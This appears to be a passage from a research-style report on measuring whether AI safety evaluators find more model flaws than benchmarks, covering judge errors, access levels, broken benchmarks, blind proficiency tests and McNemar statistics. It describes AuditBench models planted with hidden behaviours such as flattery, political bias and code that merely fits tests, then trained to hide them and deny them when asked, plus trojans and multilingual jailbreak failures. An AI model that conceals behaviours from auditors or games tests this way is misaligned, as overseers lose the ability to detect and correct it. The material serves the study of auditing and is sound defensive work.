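Suppose that two models each comply with half of all harmful requests, and that the judge is right 80% of the time about both. For the first model, the judge correctly counts 76% of the cases where the model complied and wrongly counts 16% of the cases where it didn't, so the measured compliance rate is 46%. For the second model, it counts 90% and 30% of these cases, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks considerably more dangerous, even though the two are equally dangerous.

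The same thing can happen when comparing methods instead of models. Attacks that add strings of nonsense may provoke confused answers, which some judges count as harmful, so using the same judge for the evaluator and the benchmark is not enough. The laboratory should have people check a sample of the judge's decisions on the evaluator's results and another on the benchmark's, and report the two error rates separately.

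The requests in a benchmark may also be poorly chosen. One set of supposedly forbidden requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. An evaluator should get no credit for finding that a model answers harmless questions.

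Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming done only to show that a problem exists. Much outside evaluation has this purpose, which is another reason to compare confirmed problems instead of success rates.

### Separating access from skill

An evaluator may find more than a benchmark because it has more access to the model. *Access Denied* (2025) sets out a common classification of access. Black-box access lets auditors query a model and read its output. White-box access also gives them its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and lets them retrain it. Grey-box access falls between the two, and "outside-the-box" access covers documents and internal evaluations. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that outside researchers often have only black-box access. A developer's own teams may have all four kinds.

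Access to an unsafeguarded version of the model, without the training or filters that make it refuse harmful requests, may matter most. A benchmark run on the public product may record only refusals, whereas an evaluator with the unsafeguarded version can test what the model would do if its safeguards failed. Brundage and colleagues consider such versions necessary for estimating the worst a system could do.

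Their "AI Assurance Levels" tie the confidence that an audit deserves to the access and time behind it.

| Level | Time and access | Should detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, some with filters off; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that take sophisticated prompting to reveal; intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
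| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access with all safeguards removable; safety documents and staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware supplies | Several million dollars a year |
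| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They doubted that anyone could yet carry out the two higher levels. The columns on detection record their expectations, not experimental results. If those expectations are right, an AAL-1 audit may add little to a good benchmark, because it should detect only capabilities that standard methods already reveal.

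To separate the effect of access from the effect of skill, a laboratory can run both methods with both kinds of access. If the evaluator in the invented test had the unsafeguarded version and the benchmark ran on the public one, the laboratory would also have the evaluator test the public version and run the benchmark on the unsafeguarded one.

| Flaws detected (of 50) | Public version | Unsafeguarded version |
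|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 22 (44%) | 26 (52%) |
| Evaluator | 25 (50%) | 32 (64%) |

When only the public version is used, the evaluator leads by 6 points. Running the benchmark on the unsafeguarded version adds 8 points, which the evaluator did not contribute. The remaining 6 of the original 20 points appear only when the evaluator has the unsafeguarded version, and they may reflect its skill in using that access.

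A buyer who can get the access only by hiring the evaluator may reasonably pay for the full 20-point lead, but a regulator should care how much of it comes from access. If access explains most of the lead, requiring developers to run ordinary benchmarks on versions of their models without safeguards could provide much of the benefit at a lower cost.

The design requires two teams of similar ability, because evaluators who examine the same model twice will remember what they found the first time. The laboratory should assign the models to the teams at random. For internal documents, which a benchmark cannot use, the laboratory could give the same documents to an automated tool or to a competent reader from outside the field. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) offers a procedure for studying how access, data and computing power affect an audit's success, so a laboratory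 could extend the design to data and computing power.

### Errors in the benchmarks themselves

A faulty benchmark can make an evaluator look better than it is. The benchmark raises more false alarms if its scoring program mistakes refusals for harmful answers, and misses real flaws if the program makes the opposite mistake. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a marking scheme that rejects correct answers makes the model seem less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

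Such faults are common. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent read the instructions, working environment and marking scheme of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major issue in 25.7% of the tasks, meaning one serious enough in principle to make the task unsolvable. The share was 13.2% in mathematics and 42.2% in safety and alignment, the highest of the nine fields. About half of the issues in safety benchmarks concerned the marking.

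These findings are unconfirmed, so the checks on them matter. The strongest check compared them with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of AI agents, had proposed without seeing the agent's reports. The repairs addressed 21 issues. The agent had found 14 of them exactly and another three in part. Wang and colleagues also compared their agent with the tool from *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) on lists of known errors in two scientific benchmarks. Their agent found slightly more of the errors in one benchmark and the same number in the other.

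Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of the 56 major issues they checked, or 91% counting partial matches. Applying those shares to the headline figure would leave roughly 19% to 23% of tasks with a major fault. This estimate is rough because the reviewed issues came from 12 prominent benchmarks and the agent also misses some faults. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%, which shows that the choice of tasks matters. The increase doesn't prove that the tasks were broken, since removing difficult tasks also raises scores.

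OpenAI has checked two coding benchmarks more thoroughly. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one problem, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the benchmark's 500, though people sometimes apply the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. The audit did not include the problems that o3 solved reliably.

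OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of those broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a panel of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The difference suggests that experts can disagree about what counts as a broken task, and neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the rating firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions, a separate problem discussed in "How gamed benchmarks distort the comparison".

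Anyone using a benchmark as a baseline should first have its items audited by people who have not seen the test models' scores. The comparison can then be reported both with and without the faulty items. If the evaluator's lead disappears when those items are removed, repairing the benchmark is a better use of money than paying for the evaluation.

### Harms that the benchmark does not list

Even a flawless benchmark covers only the harms its designers thought of. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) uses this point to dispute the claim that automated red-teaming has made human testers unnecessary. Automated attackers find more vulnerabilities on standard benchmarks, and at lower cost, but these tests measure how thoroughly an attacker searches a fixed list. A more thorough search cannot reveal that the list is incomplete. Gaikwad draws a comparison with pulse oximeters,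 which manufacturers calibrated mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low blood oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

Gaikwad tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 75 requests from the safety benchmark HarmBench. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) when the same requests were translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Gaikwad calculates that a gap this large would have about a 1 in 770 chance of occurring if the true rates were equal. This probably overstates the evidence, because the 375 attempts repeat the same 75 requests in five languages and so are not independent.

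A program translated the requests and another classified the answers, so some of the 35 may be errors. No Yoruba speaker checked the six answers behind that language's highest rate. Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof, which seems fair because it supports the narrow claim that an English benchmark can miss failures in other languages.

It gives less support to the conclusion that only evaluators from other backgrounds can close the gap. The requests concerned harms already on HarmBench's list, and once somebody had thought of adding the languages, an automated process found the failures on a laptop in about two hours. A better test would give native speakers and an automated tool the same model and budget, then count the kinds of harm each found that were not on the original list. Gaikwad accepts that the argument would fail if an automated attacker working from an English-centred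 list found such harms as often as local evaluators do.

The coverage argument appears to conflict with the rule that both methods should look for the same risks. If the laboratory includes only flaws within the benchmark's scope, it hides what may be the evaluator's main advantage. If it includes many flaws outside that scope, the benchmark is bound to do worse. Reporting the two groups of flaws separately avoids both problems.

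Suppose that 10 of the 50 planted flaws appear only in languages the benchmark does not use, and that the evaluator detects eight of them and the benchmark none. Among the other 40 flaws, the evaluator detects 24 (60%) and the benchmark 22 (55%). The evaluator's lead is therefore 5 percentage points within the benchmark's scope, compared with 20 across all 50 flaws. Eight of the 14 flaws that only the evaluator detects are outside that scope. Those eight matter little to a buyer whose customers all speak English, but a buyer that serves East Africa may value them more than all the rest. Someone other than the evaluator should use the benchmark's published description to sort the flaws into the two groups before the test, because any flaw the benchmark misses can seem out of scope in hindsight.

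## Knowing which problems are really there

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many real problems there are. In the invented test, the laboratory knows because it planted the flaws. With an ordinary model, nobody knows the total, so an evaluator that reports ten problems may have found nearly all of them or very few.

Using one method as the standard for judging the other decides the comparison in advance. If the laboratory had treated the evaluator's 38 findings as the truth, the evaluator would have scored 100% and the benchmark at most 53%, and the four flaws that only the benchmark detected would have counted as false alarms. If the laboratory had instead treated the benchmark's 25 alarms as the truth, the evaluator would have scored at most 80%, and the 14 flaws that only the evaluator found would have counted as false alarms.

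The standard therefore has to come from another source. A laboratory can plant flaws, hide test cases in an evaluator's routine work, ask experts to check reported findings, or wait to see which problems surface after release.

### Planted flaws

A laboratory plants a flaw by training it into a copy of a model, then checks that the copy shows it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this 56 times with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to find out which tools help an auditor most. Each copy has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or "solving" impossible programming tasks with code that merely fits the tests.

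To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some copies of the model on 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many copies then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder version of this training used only answers that did not confess. The stricter version also included confessions as examples to avoid, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that it cut the confession rate of the document-trained copies from about 51% to 2%. Combining the two planting methods with the two concealment methods gave four training configurations for each behaviour.

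The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 tool configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model judged whether any was right. The agent audited each model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 audits. The table shows the best tools and some of the least helpful.

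| Extra tool | What it does | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, automated | The model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant | 58.0% |
| User sampling, automated | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, automated | The tool supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
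| The same three techniques, operated by the agent | As above | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | The agent reads the results of audits that Petri has run | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues reported in a March 2026 blog summary that the figure for conversation alone was about 37%. In the three best configurations, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. When the agent wrote those prompts itself, the same techniques gave it no advantage over conversation. Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped on some models but never matched the best prompting tools, so buyers can't assume that deeper access alone will reveal more.

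How a model was trained affected the results as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of document-trained models with the milder concealment, but in only 22.2% of audits of conversation-trained models with the stricter kind. Automated text completion reached 86.6% on the easier group, while no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points on the harder group. If a laboratory planted all its flaws in one way, the same evaluator could therefore look excellent or poor depending on the method chosen.

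### From evidence to a correct conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by checking whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. It never tried the basic version of text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. Tools could also distract the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them. In half of these audits, it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that it almost never raised otherwise. The summaries helped it find some behaviours but led it to miss others that it would normally have found. At other times,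 the agent misinterpreted relevant evidence. Petri's summaries described one model growing more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

These failures are a good reason to test a whole evaluator instead of its tools. A firm may have excellent software, but its staff may rarely use it or may misread the results, and the buyer is paying for their conclusions. A test should therefore give the firm a model, let its staff work as they normally would, and score their final report. Skilled people may well use tools better than Haiku 4.5 did, but *AuditBench* did not test people.

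Several other features limit what the experiment can show about evaluators. With ten guesses and only 14 behaviours, someone who had read the published list and picked ten at random would be right 71% of the time, more often than the best tool. Every model has a planted behaviour, so the experiment cannot measure false alarms. The researchers also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and the published averages appear to include those 12.

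The planted behaviours are also artificial, which is the method's characteristic weakness. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make planted faults easier to find than faults that arise on their own. One planted behaviour was to praise work only when the user came from Anthropic. The agent rarely found this through conversation, but with automated user sampling it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on some versions. The sampling tool had the model write the user's messages, and the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, as in its training data. A fault that arose on its own might not leave this kind of clue.

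*AuditBench* compares tools, so it does not rank organisations or use a public benchmark as a baseline. Human teams have played similar games on a smaller scale. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective without being told what it was. They also note that people cannot repeat a test once they have learned the answer.

### Test cases hidden in routine work

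Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients cannot tell from the outside which firms can do the work. Other professions address this problem with proficiency testing, in which a laboratory analyses samples whose correct results the organiser already knows. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Proficiency Testing in Forensic Science* notes that every accredited forensic laboratory in the United States must take part. The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements that organisers can meet to show that they are competent and that their judgements of participants are valid, according to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17043 Conformity assessment*.

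For tests that have no such scheme, federal rules for clinical laboratories, published in eCFR, require the laboratory itself to verify their accuracy at least twice a year. AI evaluators could adopt a similar rule now, before anyone sets up a scheme.

Most proficiency tests are open, so analysts know they are being tested and can take more care than usual. In a 1977 study of American forensic laboratories, analysts missed more and raised more false alarms on samples disguised as ordinary work than on open tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites that study and describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center began to disguise its tests.

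The centre's quality staff invent a suspect, an address and an offence, prepare evidence with a known answer, and send it through the police property room. Some police officers let the staff submit requests in their names. Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the staff submitted 973 cases. Analysts completed 901 of them in that time, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests. Neat handwriting gave some away, because police officers' forms are usually messier. Another was given away by fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold it. Analysts who spot a test receive a gift card and explain what gave it away, which helps the staff disguise the next one.

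Hundl and colleagues traced every unexpected result to the preparation of the sample rather than to analyst error. In one case, the staff had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. In another, a cigarette contained too little of a drug to detect. Planting a flaw in an AI model can go wrong in the same two ways, by introducing an additional, unintended flaw or by making the planted one too weak to show up.

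The centre has also published detailed results for firearms, where examiners judge whether two bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports no false matches or false exclusions in 51 cases. But the examiners could also answer "inconclusive", and did so in 225 of the 558 determinations with a known answer (40.3%). When the items came from different guns, examiners ruled out a match in only 37 of 143 comparisons and called the other 106 inconclusive.

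The centre made some cases difficult on purpose, and it does not count an inconclusive answer as an error if the marks are too poor to support a decision. The error rate for items from different guns is therefore zero or 74%, depending on whether inconclusive answers count as errors. An AI evaluator can similarly avoid deciding by reporting only vague concerns. If the model is flawed, such a verdict should count as a miss. The results should also list the number of undecided verdicts separately, so that readers can see how often the evaluator reached a decision.

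In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed proficiency tests for AI evaluators, with some cases hidden in routine work where feasible. Accredited bodies would run the tests in line with ISO/IEC 17043. The proposal is at an early stage, since nobody yet certifies AI evaluators. They add that a proficiency test shows whether someone can apply a method, not whether the method can support the conclusions drawn from it. A team could follow a procedure for detecting deception perfectly and still miss most deception.

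AI evaluators handle too few cases to copy Houston's programme directly. Houston aims for tests to make up 5% of its casework, which in 2018 meant 14 toxicology cases a month but only one firearms case. At that rate, an evaluator that examined 20 models a year would receive one test. Transcripts are more plentiful, so an organisation that reads thousands of them for signs of deception could receive a few dozen with known answers each month without noticing. This would test whether its staff can recognise a problem in a transcript, but not whether they can provoke one in a model.

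Hidden tests of whole models would require a developer to pass off an altered model as a genuine candidate for release. An embedded evaluator who talks to staff every day might well see through this. The developer would also have to stop a false warning from reaching a regulator or the public. Houston, which has a similar problem, keeps its invented fingerprints out of state and national databases.

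Houston's supplies cost little apart from blood samples. The centre spent about $16,000 on the first 400 tubes. Labour costs more, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time staff. The police reduced the cost of supplies and made the tests more realistic by donating drugs and guns that they were about to destroy. AI developers could similarly lend out old model versions whose faults they found and fixed without publicity. Those faults would be real and known to the developer, so they would avoid the main weakness of planted flaws.

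### Experts who check reported findings

When nobody knows in advance what is wrong with a model, experts can examine each finding and decide whether it is real. They need a written definition of the problem and enough detail to reproduce the behaviour. The main drawback is the expert time this takes, which is why many testers use programs as judges instead.

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Scanners Lie* how much test results can depend on the judge. They ran Garak, a free program that sends a model standard attacks, against three models. Garak's own judges, most of which search for particular words or patterns, and the language model Grok-4.1 then marked the same answers. Garak's judges and Grok-4.1 disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in 22 of 25 categories of attack, and on more than half in six categories.

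In a list of confirmed problems, each wrong decision adds a false entry or removes a true one, so disagreements in opposite directions do not cancel out as they can in an overall success rate.

To compare the accuracy of Garak's judges and Grok-4.1, Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark the answers in the 22 disputed categories without seeing the other decisions. GPT-5.2 agreed with Garak's judges 72% of the time and with Grok-4.1 89% of the time. Those figures measure accuracy only if GPT-5.2 was right, and two language models may make the same mistakes. In a small check on GPT-5.2, one person, the study's first author, marked 200 answers and agreed with it on 93% of them. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 had counted an attack as successful when the human had not, so it may overcount problems.

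Adding more judges did not solve the problem, since a majority vote of three language models agreed with GPT-5.2 slightly less often than Grok-4.1 did alone. Garak's simpler judges were more accurate in four of the 22 categories, so a laboratory should check its judge on each kind of problem separately.

Human experts disagree too. In Houston, a second firearms examiner usually sees the first examiner's notes, but in 40 cases the laboratory hid them. Hundl and colleagues report that the two examiners reached different conclusions in eight of the 40 and settled all eight by discussion. Some of those differences might not have appeared if the second examiner had seen the notes. Kalkar and colleagues are also concerned that many AI evaluators share social circles and views about risk with developers' staff. Judges from those circles may all accept the same doubtful finding or dismiss the same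 real one.

Judges should not know whether a finding came from the evaluator or the benchmark, because a respected firm's name could make a weak finding more persuasive. Someone outside the comparison can rewrite every finding in the same format, remove the names of people and tools, and shuffle the order. Two judges should independently decide whether each finding is real, and a third should settle disagreements. Adding some findings already known to be true or false shows how often the judges are wrong.

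Judges may still recognize the source of a disguised finding, because an evaluator's finding is often a long conversation and a benchmark's is usually a single answer. To check for this, each judge can also guess where every finding came from. If the guesses are right much more often than chance, that should be published with the results. Even perfect judges see only the problems that somebody reported, and "Testing whether the evaluator finds more" explains the bias this creates.

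### Problems that surface after release

Real use eventually exposes some of the faults that every test missed. A laboratory can use these faults as a standard by storing dated copies of the evaluator's report and the benchmark results before release. After a fixed period, perhaps a year, it collects incidents and complaints, checks which came from the tested version, and asks judges whether the report or the benchmarks had identified each fault. This costs little, but the results arrive late, often after a newer model has replaced the one tested.

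Incident records are also incomplete. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to have access to incident and complaint records from the organisations that use a model, but note that much information about real use is never collected. These records are likely to include visible faults, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, but may never include subtle ones, such as slightly biased advice. A lack of recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator was right to report no problems.

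Incident records also understate the share of faults an evaluator found when the developer fixes some of them before release. Suppose an evaluator warns a developer about ten real faults and the developer fixes eight before release. During the next year the other two cause incidents, as do five faults that the evaluator missed. Judged by incidents alone, the evaluator found two faults out of seven (29%), although it actually found ten out of 15 (67%). To avoid this, the laboratory should have judges confirm each fault before the developer fixes it, then add the fixed faults to the count.

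### A usable test set

Planted flaws are the best starting point for most comparisons because only they supply known answers on demand. The test set should mix flawed and clean models, and the evaluator should not know how many of each it contains. The clean models need as much extra training as the flawed ones, but on harmless material. Otherwise an evaluator could identify the flawed models by detecting the extra training, without finding the flaws.

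The flaws should range from behaviour that appears in most conversations to behaviour with a rare trigger. The laboratory should plant them by at least two methods, conceal them to different degrees and, if developers agree, add some retired models with real faults. Detection rates should be reported separately for each group, because nobody knows which group most resembles the faults of future models. Before the test, a second team should confirm that every planted flaw appears under its stated trigger, to catch any that, like Houston's weak cigarette, don't work as intended.

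The American government has already run hidden tests on a large scale, though for a narrower problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme on trojans, hidden faults that make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. The organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. Research teams practised on one set, then submitted detection software, which the organisers ran on models the teams never saw. The test computers had no network connection, and teams had to wait between submissions, which made it harder to find the answers by trial and error.

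Human evaluators cannot work inside a sealed computer, but they could question the models through a remote connection while a third party keeps the list of flaws and a log of every query. If the evaluators normally work with a model's weights, the laboratory has to give them the weights and rely on a contract to keep the weights confidential.

The evaluator should submit one main finding for each model, since allowing ten guesses would reward vague suspicion. If it is allowed to add alternatives, it should rank them, and the published results should show how many models it got right with its first choice alone. Judges who do not know the source of a finding should compare it with a description of the model's flaw that was written before the test. The flaws should not come from a published list.

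Some findings will be real problems that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. A clean model may therefore still have faults, so experts should check the alarms it sets off before they are counted as false. If experts confirmed two of the evaluator's six alarms in the invented test, its false alarm rate would fall from 20% to 13%. They should also check the benchmark's three alarms.

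Each round needs new models, because evaluators remember old ones and may pass on what they learned. The laboratory can release the old models for practice. Building new ones becomes expensive as models get larger. Several of the trojan programme's rounds on images used more than 1,000 models each, but its two detection rounds on large language models used 24 and 147.

The evaluators' time may be an even tighter limit. SecureBio had four business days with Astra. At that pace, a team would need 320 working days, or more than a year, to examine 80 models. If it spent the 20 days per model that evaluators often consider necessary, it would need more than six years. A human team could examine perhaps a dozen models in a round, chosen at random from the full set, so measuring the team's detection rate with any precision would take several rounds.

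## Testing whether the evaluator finds more

In the invented test, the evaluator detected 32 of the 50 planted flaws and the benchmark detected 22. With another 50 flawed models, the gap might have been wider or disappeared. A statistical test estimates how often luck alone would produce a gap this large. The choice of statistical test depends on whether the buyer would drop the benchmark or keep it.

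### Replacing the benchmark

Both methods examined the same models, so each model gives a pair of results. Both methods succeeded on 18 flawed models and both failed on 14. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which compares language models in the same way, notes that pairs in agreement "carry no information about a difference". Only the 18 models on which the methods disagreed help to decide which is better. On 14 of those, the evaluator succeeded and the other method failed.

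If the two methods were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other. Eighteen disagreements can fall in 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways, and in 4,048 of these, four or fewer favour the benchmark, a probability of 1.5%. An equally lopsided result in the benchmark's favour would also count, so the probability doubles to 3.1%. This is the exact version of McNemar's test, and its p-value, 0.031, is below the conventional threshold of 0.05 for statistical significance. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this lopsided if the methods were equally good, not the chance that they are equally good.

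McNemar's test has other versions, which do not always agree. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares them in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference to find. A test with a 5% threshold should raise a false positive at most 5% of the time, but one that does so much less often wastes data. The table shows the paper's results beside the p-values from the invented test.

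| Version | p-value in the invented test | Average false positive rate | Pairs needed to detect a 15-point difference (80% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.031 | 2.0% | 113 |
| Approximate | 0.018 | 4.3% | 103 |
| Approximate, with continuity correction | 0.034 | 1.9% | 114 |
| Mid-p | 0.019 | 3.5% | 104 |

The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the exact split observed, here 14 to 4, from the exact p-value. Fagerland and colleagues recommend it and advise against both the exact test and the continuity correction. Recent papers on language models use different versions. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbots' answers, uses the continuity correction, while *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which describes a Yiddish language model, uses the exact test. The exact test is defensible for a regulator who wants a guarantee that false positives stay below 5%. The calculations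 here use the exact test, but a laboratory that plans to use the mid-p version needs somewhat fewer models.

A p-value does not tell a buyer how large the lead is. For that the buyer needs an interval around the net difference. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary from one set of models to another, is

**standard error = √(disagreements − (wins − losses)² / models) / models**

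For the invented test, the standard error is √(18 − 10²/50) / 50 = 4/50, or 8 percentage points. The 95% interval is the 20-point lead plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 4 to 36 points. At the costs assumed earlier, the most a buyer should pay to replace the benchmark could be anywhere from about $51,000 to $553,000. The test is therefore fairly good evidence that the evaluator detects more, but it gives very little guidance on how much to pay for it.

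### Testing the false alarms

The same test applies to the 30 clean models. The evaluator alone flagged four of them and the benchmark alone flagged one, which gives a p-value of 0.38. With only five disagreements, the exact test could not have found a significant difference, because even a five-to-nil split has a p-value of 0.06. The result therefore does not show that the two methods raise false alarms equally often. The 95% interval for the difference in false-alarm rates runs from 4 percentage points lower for the evaluator to 24 points higher.

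To show that the rates are comparable, the laboratory must set a tolerable difference before the test and show that the whole interval lies below it. Medical statisticians call this a noninferiority test. The laboratory needs about 130 clean models for an 80% chance of success if the tolerable difference is 10 points, the true rates are equal, and the methods disagree as often as they did here.

The evaluator may detect more flawed models only because it raises alarms more readily. When the benchmark's threshold is 10% instead of 20%, both methods raise six false alarms. Where the two then disagree on flawed models, the evaluator is right 10 times and the benchmark six. The p-value rises to 0.45, and the interval shifts down to between −8 and 24 points. The significant result at the original threshold is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator is better at telling flawed models from clean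 ones.

### Adding the evaluator to the benchmark

McNemar's test doesn't help a buyer who would keep the benchmark and add the evaluator, because two methods together can never detect fewer flaws than one of them alone. The combination found 36 flaws and the benchmark found 22, so all 14 disagreements are flaws that only the combination found, and the p-value is about 0.0001. Any second method that found 14 extra flaws would give the same p-value, even one that flagged models at random and guessed what was wrong with them.

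A confidence interval for the share of extra flaws the evaluator found is more informative. The evaluator found 14 extra flaws, which is 28% of the 50, with a 95% interval of 17% to 42% by Wilson's method. This shows how much the evaluator adds, but not whether a cheaper addition would have done as well.

A fairer comparison would be to spend the money and attention on a second cheap test instead. For example, the laboratory could also run a second public benchmark, chosen in advance, and look at the 28 flaws the first one missed.

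| | Second benchmark detects | Second benchmark misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator detects | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Evaluator misses | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 6 | 22 | 28 |

Of the 12 flaws that only the evaluator or only the second benchmark found, the evaluator found 10, for an exact p-value of 0.039. Its lead is 8 of all 50 flaws, or 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 29. This is evidence that the evaluator is a better addition than the second benchmark. But the buyer could also run both benchmarks and then add the evaluator. The second benchmark would already have found 4 of the evaluator's 14 extra flaws, so the expected gain from hiring the evaluator would fall from $448,000 to $320,000, before accounting for false alarms.

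The two candidates need comparable false alarm rates here too. The first benchmark left 27 clean models unflagged, and the evaluator flagged four of those. If the second benchmark flagged only one of them, it might have found several more flaws with a less strict threshold. The laboratory should use separate models to set a threshold at which the second benchmark adds about as many false alarms as the evaluator.

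A study can also run the first benchmark again as the second test. If an evaluator adds no more than this repeat does, its only contribution is the benefit of testing a second time.

### Flaws that resemble one another

All these calculations treat the 50 flawed models as 50 separate pieces of evidence, which they may not be. Suppose the laboratory planted each of ten types of flaw in five models. An evaluator will probably find flattery in most of the five flattering models if it knows how to look for it, and will miss most of them if it doesn't.

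Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation. It is zero if models with the same type of flaw are no more alike than any others, and one if they always give the same result. What matters here is the correlation in the paired difference, meaning the evaluator's result minus the benchmark's. The variance of the net difference grows by a factor of

**1 + (models per type − 1) × correlation**

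With a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 50 models provide about as much information as 23 unrelated ones. The standard error rises from 8 points to about 12, and the 95% interval becomes −3 to 43 points, so the evaluator's lead is no longer significant. The variance estimate is also uncertain because there are so few types, and an interval that allows for this runs from about −7 to 47 points.

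Adding more models of the same types would hardly help. If the laboratory doubled the number of models to 100 but kept the ten types, they would provide about as much information as 27 unrelated models, and adding still more could never raise that figure above 33. Planting a different flaw in each of the 50 models would avoid the problem without taking more of the evaluators' time, although the laboratory would have more flaws to design. The 56 models in *AuditBench* share 14 behaviours, so a comparison of evaluators on them would need this correction.

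When flaws come in types, a simple test can replace the exact test. The analyst adds up the evaluator's wins and losses within each type, then considers every way of swapping the two methods' results, keeping each type's results together. Ten types allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The p-value is the share of combinations that give a gap at least as large as the observed one. The test doesn't require an estimate of the correlation.

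Ordinary benchmark comparisons have the same weakness. When *MameLoshnLM* tests whether its model finds the dictionary form of words more accurately than Llama 3.1 8B, it counts each token as a separate pair. Mistakes on repeated words are probably correlated, so the evidence may be weaker than the p-values suggest. Several rewordings of one harmful request in a safety benchmark cause the same problem.

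### How many models the test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. Researchers commonly plan for at least 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of underpowered experiments on language software, shows that the power of McNemar's test depends on the number of items, the true difference and how often the two systems agree. The table applies this to flawed models, assuming that the flaws are unrelated. It uses the approximate version of the test, and the exact version would need a somewhat larger sample.

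| Share of flawed models on which the methods disagree | Models needed, true lead of 20 points | Models needed, true lead of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 45 | 186 |
| 36% | 69 | 281 |
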